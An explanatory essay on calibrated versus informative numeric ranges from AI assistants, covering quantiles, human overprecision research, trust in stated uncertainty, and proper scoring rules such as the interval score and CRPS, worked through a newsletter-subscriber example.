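# How an AI assistant should balance informativeness against calibration in numeric estimates

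## What makes a numeric range calibrated, and what makes it informative?

A numeric range, or prediction interval, gives two bounds for an unknown quantity and a probability that the true value lies between them. Weather forecasters and economists have long used such ranges, and AI assistants built on large language models now give them too, sometimes without being asked. *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), reports that models such as GPT-5.1 answer a question about Montreal's population in 2027 with a range rather than a single figure. Ranges should be calibrated, meaning that they contain the true value about as often as their probabilities imply, and informative (statisticians say sharp), meaning that they are narrow enough to rule out many values. Widening a range makes it more likely to contain the true value but less useful.

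Suppose the owner of a new local newsletter asks an assistant how many people will subscribe in the first year. The assistant could answer "1,000", "900 to 1,100", or "between 1 and 10 million". The single number gives the owner something to plan with, but no idea whether 3,000 would be a surprise. The owner would infer from the narrow range that the assistant knows a lot about newsletters like this one, and would plan badly if it doesn't. The widest range is almost certain to be right, but it adds nothing to what the owner already knew.

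### Belief, quantiles and ranges

To do better, the assistant needs a probability for each possible count. The newsletter will have only one first year, so this probability can't be a frequency over repeated trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* discusses this difficulty as the problem of the single case. The usual solution is to treat probability as degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they would pay, or accept, for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who is 90% sure that the count will lie between two bounds would consider 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. Because the definition requires only prices, it applies to a language model as readily as to a person.

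A person's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be foolish. Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of this theory in the 1920s, argued that someone who judges toadstools by their colour should set the probability that a yellow one is unwholesome to the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. You can't tell from one toadstool whether that probability was right, so calibration is a property of the record that a habit of judgement produces over many cases.

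A belief about a number spreads probability over many values, and quantiles describe that spread. The 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. A range runs from a lower quantile to a higher one. Its width is the difference between them, and its stated level is the probability that the outcome falls between them. A 90% range normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side. Coverage is the share of a set of ranges that contain the true value, and the set is calibrated when its coverage equals the stated level. If only 70% of a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value, the ranges are too narrow for their stated level, which is called overprecision.

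Suppose the assistant's belief about the subscriber count is lognormal, with a median of 1,000 and a log standard deviation of 1, so the natural logarithm of the count is normally distributed. This distribution suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and that people tend to misjudge by a factor rather than a fixed amount. Here, a count below 500 is exactly as likely as one above 2,000. Each quantile equals 1,000 × e^z, where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. At the 90th percentile, z is about 1.28 and the count is 3,602.

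| Stated level | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 509 | 1,963 | 1,454 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 278 | 3,602 | 3,324 | 13 |
| 90% | 193 | 5,180 | 4,987 | 27 |

All three rows describe the same belief, and giving any of them would be equally honest. An assistant that always gives ranges labeled 50% is perfectly calibrated if half of them contain the true value. Calibration depends on whether the label is accurate, so the assistant can choose the level to suit what the asker needs. Under this belief, the range "900 to 1,100" has only an 8% chance of containing the true value. Labeling it an 8% range would be honest, though odd, but as a 90% range it would be far too narrow. If the assistant gave no level, nobody could check whether the range was calibrated.

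For the same reason, width is a fair way to compare two forecasters only when both state the same confidence level. The 50% range in the table is less than a third as wide as the 90% range, but it doesn't reflect more knowledge.

### What coverage misses

Coverage is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether a range is informative. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a model whose every range ran from minus infinity to plus infinity would never miss. Its coverage would be 100%, which is too high for a 90% label, but a forecaster could fix this by giving the unlimited range nine times in ten and an impossible one, such as "between minus 2 and minus 1 subscribers", the tenth time. In the long run, this gives 90% coverage on any set of questions without telling the reader anything about the answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive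 inference*, consider the same method with an empty set in place of the impossible range, and call the result "meaningless".

Recording average width as well as coverage would expose this forecaster, whose average width is infinite, but a subtler strategy can still score well on both measures. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine two doctors whose patients recover within four years in 60% of cases and within five years in 80%. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a randomly chosen three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0", meaning that they will recover at once. Bob's coverage is 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, the same as Alice's, and his average width is 3.75 years, which is narrower than her 4. Yet he misinforms a quarter of his patients and might give the same patient a different answer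 on another day.

Bob's trick works because going from 60% to 80% raises the level by a third and the width by only a quarter. It would backfire with the newsletter, where going from 80% to 90% raises the level by an eighth and the width by half. Average width is therefore a reasonable guide for many beliefs but an unsafe one in general. Min and colleagues recommend also checking how much the range for one question changes from run to run, which is sensible for language models because their replies vary between samples.

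A common problem is that ranges are calibrated across all questions together but badly off for particular kinds. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a treatment will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right 95% of the time overall and never right for patients under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right more than 95% of the time. Ranges of one fixed width cause a milder version of this problem. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) shows a fixed-width band that covers 90% of outcomes overall, but nearly 100% where outcomes vary little and well below 90% where they vary a lot. An assistant that put the same margin on every answer would give ranges that are too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones, and its overall coverage would not reveal this.

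Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can guarantee the right coverage for every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. When cases differ in continuous ways, such a guarantee requires ranges of infinite expected width almost everywhere. They also prove that even if a method only has to guarantee 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, it can do essentially no better than crude remedies such as giving everybody a 99.5% range. For the newsletter belief, this would widen the range from 141–7,099 to 60–16,561. A forecaster can still guarantee coverage within a limited collection of groups chosen in advance.

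Choosing the groups takes judgement. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frequencies alone don't give a single answer. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose a test that doesn't require a list of groups. They train a classifier to predict, from the features of each case, whether the range will contain the truth. If the classifier beats a constant prediction of 90%, coverage is off for some kind of case.

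A forecaster must also be able to recognise the kinds of question before the answer is known. Qin and Andriushchenko found that the coverage of language models' ranges falls as the true value grows, and they take this as a sign that models handle large scales poorly. They may well be right, but coverage would fall somewhat even with perfect calibration, because sorting questions by their true answers groups the unexpectedly high outcomes together. For example, the newsletter's 90% range misses whenever the count exceeds 5,180, even if the range was well judged.

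### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome is known.

Gneiting and colleagues motivated the rule with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer draws a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and uses it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% ranges covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's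 covered 90.7%, so coverage hardly separates them. But the ideal forecaster's ranges were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. Two more forecasters, whose forecasts were deliberately distorted, also came within a percentage point of 90%, with average widths between those two.

The ideal forecaster in this example is also the one who is calibrated within each kind of day. The climatological range always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0, but only 63% of the time when μ is 2. Using μ both corrects this uneven coverage and narrows the range. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves more generally that more information always improves the expected score of an ideal forecast, unless it leaves the forecast unchanged.

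Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecaster. They distinguished several senses of calibration and showed that some are too weak, since a forecaster can satisfy them and still be sharper than the ideal one. Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, objected that the simulation is unrealistic in some ways for time-series forecasting, and so gives poor grounds for calling the existing calibration tests inadequate. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: A Comment*, complained that neither side had defined calibration generally enough. Mitchell and Wallis's objection has less force for an assistant than for an economist predicting a single series, because an assistant answers questions on unrelated subjects and can easily get into the habit of falling back on a broad historical average.

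A more practical gap is that "sharpness subject to calibration" doesn't cover forecasters who are slightly miscalibrated, as nearly all are. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) argues for a broader principle on the ground that it should cover their forecasts too. Suppose one assistant's 90% ranges average 4,000 in width and cover 90% of the answers, while another's average 3,000 and cover 87%. "Sharpness subject to calibration" doesn't rank the two unless someone decides how much extra width is acceptable to avoid a miss, and scoring rules exist to set that tradeoff. The principle also doesn't determine whether a 50% or a 90% range would serve the newsletter's owner better.

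### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

At a fixed confidence level, the honest way to narrow a range is to learn more, so it matters how much of the width more knowledge could remove. Researchers usually call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the part due to chance aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the subscriber count comes from the assistant not knowing the size of the owner's existing mailing list, and the rest comes from chance events during the year. Once the assistant learns the size of the list, the standard deviation of the logarithm drops from 1 to 0.5. If the median happens to stay at 1,000, the range shrinks from 193–5,180 to 439–2,276 and still has a 90% chance of containing the count.

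The line between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing knowledge is not always sharp. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the standard example of pure chance.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against equating epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty that more data would remove. In Young's example, a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixes every label in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are coin flips. One observation from the first region would reveal the bit, but no amount of data from the second would. Young therefore divides ignorance into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data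 from elsewhere would remove. Uncertainty about the mailing list is of the second kind, because records of a thousand other newsletters might not reduce it, while one question to the owner would resolve it.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that for assistants the border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves during the conversation. Uncertainty from an ambiguous request looks irreducible until the assistant asks what the user meant, and uncertainty from a missing fact looks reducible until a search finds nothing. They conclude that the two-way division does not suit such systems. When setting the width of a range, it is enough to consider whether the assistant could learn anything before answering that would narrow it. An assistant that can ask about the mailing list should ask, and one that has to answer in a single reply should keep the range wide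 enough to reflect that uncertainty.

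## Which ranges do people give, and which do they prefer to receive?

People often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked respondents whether "140 to 150" or "50 to 300" was the better estimate of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Although the respondents knew that the correct answer was 159, which only the wider range contains, 90% chose "140 to 150".

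Ilan Yaniv, a psychologist, and Dean Foster, a statistician, explained the result as a tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness. Their model gives each estimate a penalty, which Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, write as

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. A lower L is better. The fraction measures the error in widths, so an error of 10 adds little to L if the range is 50 wide and a lot if it is 2 wide. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, give the example of two men who both reach a meeting at 5:15. The one who promised "5:00 pm" seems later than the one who promised "fivish". The term α ln(g) penalizes vagueness. Because it is logarithmic, doubling the width adds the same amount to L whether the range grows from 5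 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. The constant α sets the weight of vagueness relative to error, and Yaniv and Foster put it at 0.74.

In the UN example, "140 to 150" has a midpoint of 145, so its error is 14, or 1.4 widths. Its width of 10 adds 0.74 × ln(10), or 1.70, for a total of 3.10. The range "50 to 300" has a midpoint of 175 and an error of 16, which is only 0.06 widths, but its width of 250 adds 4.09, for a total of 4.15. The range most people preferred, "140 to 150", therefore has the lower total, as it would for any α above about 0.42. The two midpoints are almost equally far from the answer, 159, so the ranges differ mainly in width and in whether they contain it. The formula has no separate term for whether a range contains the answer.

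The formula also implies a best width. If a forecaster expects to be wrong by e on average, the expected penalty for a range of width g is e/g + α ln(g). This is smallest when g = e/α, or about 1.35e when α is 0.74, so the range extends about two thirds of the expected error on each side of the best guess. Someone with a calibrated, normally distributed belief who followed this rule would give ranges that contain the truth only 41% of the time. For the newsletter belief in the previous section, the expected error around the median of 1,000 is about 1,126 subscribers, so the best range would be 240 to 1,760, which has a 64% chance of containing the count. A reader whose preferences match the formula would prefer a range close to 50% over a 90% one.

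Isengildina and Mattos tested the model by asking 39 students how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price. As the model predicts, the students paid less for wider forecasts and, on the whole, for larger errors. But they also paid about $4 more, on a base of roughly $30, if the forecast contained the final price. A forecast therefore loses value when the price falls just outside its range, which researchers call a boundary effect. The 1995 formula has no term for this effect. The size of the premium may differ for other questions. With the weights that Isengildina and Mattos estimated, "50 to 300" would score slightly better than "140 to 150", but 90% of respondents chose "140 to 150".

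Yaniv and Foster's respondents also judged the estimates already knowing the correct answers, so they lost nothing by preferring a near miss. If someone had to order a flag for each of the UN's 159 members before learning the number, relying on "140 to 150" would leave them short.

### The ranges people produce

People who make estimates also seem to prefer narrow ranges. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave three groups of students the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group saw several printed scales for each question, for example one divided into centuries, one into decades and one into years. They marked a single interval on whichever scale they "felt comfortable with", as if a friend had asked. Another group gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The third group gave a best guess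 and a plus-or-minus error.

| Method | Students | Ranges containing the truth | Typical width | Typical widening needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval on a chosen scale | 44 | 55% | 11.4 | 9 times |
| 95% range | 43 | 43% | 13.2 | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus an error | 44 | 45% | 12.9 | 15 times |

The demand for 95% confidence made almost no difference to the widths, which did not differ significantly among the three groups. The students who had to be 95% sure were right less than half the time. The 55% for the printed scales is a little inflated because the coarsest scale always contained the answer. Without the responses on that scale, the figure drops to 46%.

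Yaniv and Foster were partly trying to explain why people give ranges that are too narrow, a result Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa first reported in 1969. In that study, students' 98% ranges missed the truth 42% of the time instead of 2%. Business managers did no better on questions about their own industries, where their 90% ranges contained the answer between 38% and 58% of the time. The wording of the question also affects how often ranges contain the truth. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that 80% ranges did so 39% of the time when people named a range directly, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper bounds as answers to separate questions.

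The width of a student's range did give some indication of the size of the error. Within each group, the average correlation between the logarithm of a student's width and the logarithm of the error was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of that correlation would arise anyway, because the quantities differed so much in size. A student who always allowed 10% either way would give wider ranges for larger numbers and also make larger errors on them. The printed scales provide better evidence, because the students evidently saved the finest scale for questions they knew something about. Their answers on it were right 56% of the time, compared with 51% on the second coarsest. Yaniv and Foster calculated that if the students had used the finest scale for every question, they would have been right only 5% of the time.

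Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a prediction of how large the error will be. A student who names a decade is likely to be off by up to two decades, but rarely by a century. This helps people interpret a range someone gives them, but it doesn't make a 95% label any more accurate.

The amount of widening the students needed suggests that they didn't only prefer informative answers, but probably also underestimated how wrong they could be. A forecaster with calibrated, normally distributed beliefs who chose widths by the 1995 formula would have to widen them by a factor of about 3.6 to reach 95% coverage. In the group that gave 95% ranges, the median factor was 17 and the lowest was 5. The individual factors are rough because each depends on a few of the student's worst misses. Still, a preference for informative answers can account for 43% coverage much more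 easily than for misses this large.

Even so, widening the ranges to correct them would often make them useless. Suppose a student estimates the US population at 200 to 260 million. Making that range 5 times as wide gives 80 to 380 million, and making it 17 times as wide gives a range from below zero to 740 million.

Yaniv and Foster trace the narrowness of these ranges to the norms of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers expect each other to be informative as well as truthful, and a forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% sounds evasive even though it is likely to be right. The timing of rewards also favors narrow ranges, because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but can judge its accuracy only after learning the answer, which may be much later or never. The same would be true of people who rate an assistant's replies for training,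 if they rate them before they know the answer.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied what happens when the aims of being informative and being confident conflict. People need to know enough about a question to find an answer that is both precise enough to be worth giving and safe enough to meet their own standard of confidence. Respondents could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but they often gave answers that fell short of that standard, particularly when they knew little. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid the conflict.

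### Are narrow ranges a mistake?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow ranges can be reasonable even when people call them 90% ranges. In *Good Guesses* (2021), they propose that people who are unsure of an answer make a guess that balances its chance of being true against how much it rules out. A false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth J raised to the power of the share of possible answers it excludes, where J measures how much the speaker cares about being informative.

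Suppose three candidates have 45%, 35% and 20% chances of winning an election. Naming the favourite excludes two of the three answers, so its expected value is 0.45 × J^(2/3). Naming the top two excludes one, for an expected value of 0.80 × J^(1/3). The favourite alone is the better guess once J exceeds about 5.6. Answering "who do you think will win?" with one name is normal in such a case, so values of J around 6 can't be unusual.

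Dorst and Mandelkern's *The case for overconfidence is overstated* applies the theory to ranges. If the UK's population could fall in any of ten bands of 10 million people, "60 to 80 million" excludes eight of them and "50 to 100 million" excludes five. Suppose someone thinks the narrower range has a 60% chance of being right and the wider one a 90% chance. The narrower range is then the better guess if J is above about 3.9. In the paper's simulations, guessers with perfectly calibrated beliefs began to look overprecise at a J of 3 or 4.

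Dorst and Mandelkern cite three findings that are hard to explain if people simply think they know more than they do. First, the confidence level people are asked for barely affects the width of their ranges, and in one study 99% ranges were statistically indistinguishable from 75% ranges. Second, people don't believe their own labels. Participants who had given ten 90% ranges estimated on average that six of them were right. The third is Soll and Klayman's result. A narrower range excludes more answers, but when someone asks for a lower bound alone, "60 million" is no more specific than "50 million", so people gain nothing by raising it.

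Dorst and Mandelkern's measure avoids an odd feature of Yaniv and Foster's formula, which can favor a range that the speaker knows is wrong. Suppose a bulk order will bring a newsletter either exactly 0 or exactly 100 subscribers, with equal chances. Under Yaniv and Foster's formula, no range has a better expected penalty than "16 to 84". In Dorst and Mandelkern's theory, that guess is worthless because it can't be true. However, their measure depends on a list of possible answers. They stop the list for the UK's population at 100 million, but a newsletter's subscriber count has no such natural limit, and a higher limit makes any given range look more informative.

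Readers of the post objected that none of this excuses a wrong answer to a clear question. One commenter agreed that people probably use something like 50% ranges in daily life, but pointed out that the researchers had asked for 90%. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that the participants misunderstand the question. They compare the mistake to errors in the Stroop task, in which people asked to name the colour of the ink read out the word instead. On their account, guessing informatively is a good habit that causes errors in an unusual test, just as reading words automatically is.

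Another commenter said that the ranges would be irrational if people kept giving them when rewarded for calibration. The post's author replied that, to his knowledge, most of the studies do not reward honest ranges. He thought such a reward would be hard to design, because rewarding accuracy alone encourages people to widen their ranges, but he expected that some sensible way existed. One way is the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses and is explained in the next section. The theory predicts that people rewarded in this way would give wider ranges, so it could be tested.

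I find the objection decisive for an assistant, though not for the way people talk.

An assistant can work out what it believes before deciding what to report, so it can be informative without misstating its confidence. If a user asks when a guest will arrive, "around 5:30" is a better reply than "between 5 and 8", and it doesn't claim 90% certainty. If the user asks for a 90% range, "between 5 and 8" may be the right answer.

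### Does a range cost the adviser trust?

Advisers might still avoid ranges for fear of seeming ignorant. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies of whether adding a range to advice affects how much people follow it. The 17,615 participants earned money for accurately predicting sports results, COVID-19 deaths or the answers of other survey respondents. After making a prediction, they saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range, and could use it in place of their own or move towards it. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies, which makes the results more relevant to an AI assistant.

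In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In the survey study, participants chose the adviser's guess over their own 34.8% of the time when it came alone, 40.6% with a 75% range and 40.8% with a 95% range.

People may still care about width. The survey study's ranges were similar in width, such as 50 to 62 and 46 to 66, while the wider UN estimate was 25 times as wide as the narrower one. The study's participants also saw only one adviser, so they couldn't choose a more precise one. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier research in which people tended to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates, and preferred overconfident advisers when they couldn't easily check accuracy.

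Ranges also made bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the advice was random and worse than participants' own predictions, but adding a range still raised the share who took it from 31.1% to 35.4%. An assistant that gives a range can therefore gain more influence than its accuracy justifies.

Part of the reason may be that people use a range to check their own estimate. In the survey study, showing the 95% range raised the rate of following the advice from 36.3% to 46.3% when a participant's own guess lay outside it. When the guess lay inside, the rate fell from 31.7% to 28.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, participants whose guesses lay inside the range gave the advice significantly less weight when they saw the range. If so, an assistant whose ranges are too narrow would do extra harm, because it would exclude more of the users' own reasonable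 estimates and push those users to abandon them.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) directly measured how stating uncertainty affects trust. In four online experiments, 4,249 participants read short news-style texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

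A field experiment with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website found a similar result. Readers who saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but they didn't trust it significantly less. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't clearly change how uncertain the figure seemed. An assistant that only adds "roughly" to a number may therefore not convey its uncertainty to the user, while a vague warning may reduce trust more than a range would.

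*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Gaertig and Simmons's participants, by contrast, gave a COVID-19 forecast more weight when it came with a range. The two results are compatible, since someone may use a forecast while trusting scientists less in general.

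Giving a range without a best estimate can lower trust in the number. Trust fell significantly when van der Bles and colleagues reported that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", but not when they gave a best estimate of 116,000 before the same range. For the newsletter, this favours "about 1,000 subscribers, with an 80% chance of between 278 and 3,602" over the range alone.

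## How do scoring rules set the price of width against the price of a miss?

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, so a rule for ranges has to fix how much extra width is worth accepting to avoid a miss. The most common rule is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from l to u with a stated level of 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

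The interval score adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing, which is 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. In *FinBench*, Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) apply the score to language models' 80% ranges for stock returns, and call the two faults it penalizes "cowardice" (too wide) and "recklessness" (too narrow, and wrong).

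Suppose two assistants share the earlier belief about the newsletter, a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 and a log standard deviation of 1. One reports its true 90% range, 193 to 5,180. The other reports 500 to 2,000 and also calls it a 90% range, although under their shared belief, that range has only a 51% chance of containing the count.

| Range labeled 90% | Score if 1,500 subscribe | Score if 6,000 subscribe | Expected score |
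|---|---|---|---|
| 193 to 5,180 | 4,987 | 21,387 | 8,423 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 1,500 | 81,500 | 13,147 |

The honest range has a much better expected score, but the narrow range would still score better about 65% of the time. It would win by a moderate amount in those cases and lose by a large amount in the rest. Someone comparing two assistants on a handful of questions could therefore easily prefer the overprecise one.

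### Why the best report is a pair of quantiles

The effect of moving one bound shows why honesty pays. Raising u by one subscriber adds 1 to the width for certain. It also saves 2/α whenever the outcome lies above u. The derivative of the expected score with respect to u is therefore

1 − (2/α) × P(outcome > u)

which is zero when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2. In the same way, the derivative with respect to l is −1 + (2/α) × P(outcome < l), which is zero when the chance of an outcome below l is α/2. Both derivatives increase as the bound rises, so these points are minima. The best report runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, whatever shape the belief has. At 90%, an extra subscriber of width is worth its cost as long as the chance of exceeding the upper bound is more than 1 in 20.

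A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Many proper rules exist for a pair of quantiles, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the interval score is essentially the only one, within the standard family, that treats misses above and below alike and is unaffected by adding a constant to every number.

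The number α sets how heavily the score penalizes a miss relative to width. If both assistants had labeled their ranges 50%, each unit of distance outside the range would have counted as much as only 4 units of width. The expected scores would then have been 5,674 for the wide range and 3,829 for the narrow one, which reverses the ranking. The two ranges tie when a unit of distance counts as much as about 8.5 units of width, which corresponds to a stated level of 76%. Because the rule is proper, honest reporting gives the best expected score at any α, but someone still has to choose α based on how much a miss would harm the user.

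### From one quantile to a whole distribution

Because the two bounds have separate optima, the interval score splits into two parts, one for each quantile. Each part is a pinball loss. For a reported quantile q at level τ, the loss is

- τ × (outcome − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − outcome) if it is below

Raising the reported value q slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit when the outcome is above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below q. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)), where F(q) is the believed chance of an outcome below q. This simplifies to F(q) − τ, so the best report is the value with probability τ below it. For the 95th percentile, an outcome above the report adds 19 times as much loss per unit of error as one below. For the median, the two rates are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

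The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for its two bounds. If 6,000 people subscribe, the loss is 290 for the lower bound of 193 and 779 for the upper bound of 5,180. Twenty times their sum gives the 21,387 in the table. The pinball loss also applies to one-sided answers, such as "I'm 95% sure you won't get more than 5,180".

A forecaster who gives several ranges needs a way to combine their scores. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score used by the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected a median and 11 ranges from each team. For a median m and K ranges, it is

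[½ × |outcome − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of range k)] / (K + ½)

In the weighted interval score, the weight αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in each interval score, so every range adds one point per unit of distance missed and αₖ/2 points per unit of width. Wide ranges with high stated levels have a small αₖ, so each unit of their width adds little. With the newsletter's median and its 50%, 80% and 90% ranges, the score is 342 if 1,500 people subscribe and 3,057 if 6,000 do. A single guess of 1,000 would have scored 500 and 5,000, because the weighted interval score of a point forecast is its absolute error. By August 2026, *EpiFlow* (2026) described the score as the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology.

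As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which applies to a complete distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ outcome})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast chance of an outcome at or below z, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The CRPS measures how far the forecast's cumulative curve lies from that step, and it equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. For the newsletter, it is 353 if the true count is 1,500 subscribers and 3,761 if it is 6,000. The three ranges approximate the first figure well and the second less well, because their quantiles are concentrated near the ends of the distribution. With the 23 quantiles the Forecast Hub required, Bracher's team found almost perfect agreement between the two scores on past influenza forecasts.

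Those influenza forecasts also include a case where the better-calibrated model had the worse score. In the 2016/2017 season, two models, KCDE and SARIMA, gave ranges of similar width for the following week. KCDE's 80% ranges contained every outcome, and SARIMA's contained 88%. SARIMA was closer to its stated level, but KCDE had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. KCDE's ranges were more useful because they missed no outcomes and were no wider than SARIMA's, even though the 80% label understated their coverage. Labeling them with a higher percentage would make them more useful still.

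### Distance or density

The main alternative to these scores is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability or density that the forecast gave to the true value. It ignores how the forecast spread the rest of its probability. The interval score and the CRPS depend on distance from the true value, so they penalize a near miss less than a far one.

Bracher and colleagues illustrate the difference between the log score and the weighted interval score with two forecasts of a count, such as hospital beds needed. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The count turns out to be 190, far above both means. Lower is better on both scores. F has the better log score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its heavier tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. G has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 to 103.9,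 because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have been badly short either way, with 118 beds under F and 128 under G.

For planning, then, a score based on distance seems the better guide, but the log score has the advantage of penalizing false certainty severely. If a forecast gives zero probability to what then happens, the log score is infinite, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions. In the 2016/2017 season, two related influenza models with fairly accurate centers but overly thin tails did comparatively well on the interval-based scores and exceptionally badly on the log score. Bracher's team accept that the log score may be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe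 consequences.

An assistant that gives only ranges usually can't be given a log score, because a few quantiles don't determine a density. The scorer would have to assume a shape for the distribution, and that assumption would matter most beyond the outermost range, where log scores are worst.

Capping the log score removes the infinite penalties but makes the rule improper, as happened when the US influenza forecasting challenge cut off scores at −10 (higher scores are better). Once an outcome is so improbable that its score reaches −10, lowering its probability further doesn't reduce the score. A forecaster can then gain by moving the remaining probability from remote outcomes to likely ones, which produces the thin tails that the log score is supposed to discourage.

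### Plausible rules that reward the wrong range

A simpler rule would set the score to the width of the range plus a fixed penalty c for any miss, however large. The expected score is then (u − l) + c × P(miss), and lower is better. Raising u by a small amount d adds d to the width and reduces the expected penalty by about c × d times the density at u, so widening helps only while that density exceeds 1/c. The best range therefore contains only the values whose density is above 1/c, at least when the belief has a single peak.

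The belief about the newsletter's subscriber count peaks near 368, where its density is about 1/1,520 per subscriber. If the penalty for a miss is below about 1,520, the best report is a single point, which is almost certain to be wrong. For the best report to be a range with a 90% chance of containing the count, the penalty would have to be about 20,700. That penalty wouldn't produce 90% ranges on other questions. For a normally distributed belief, the best report would be a single point if the standard deviation were 10,000, and a range with a more than 99.9% chance of being right if it were 10. The rule doesn't use the stated confidence level, so changing the level without changing the range has no effect on the score.

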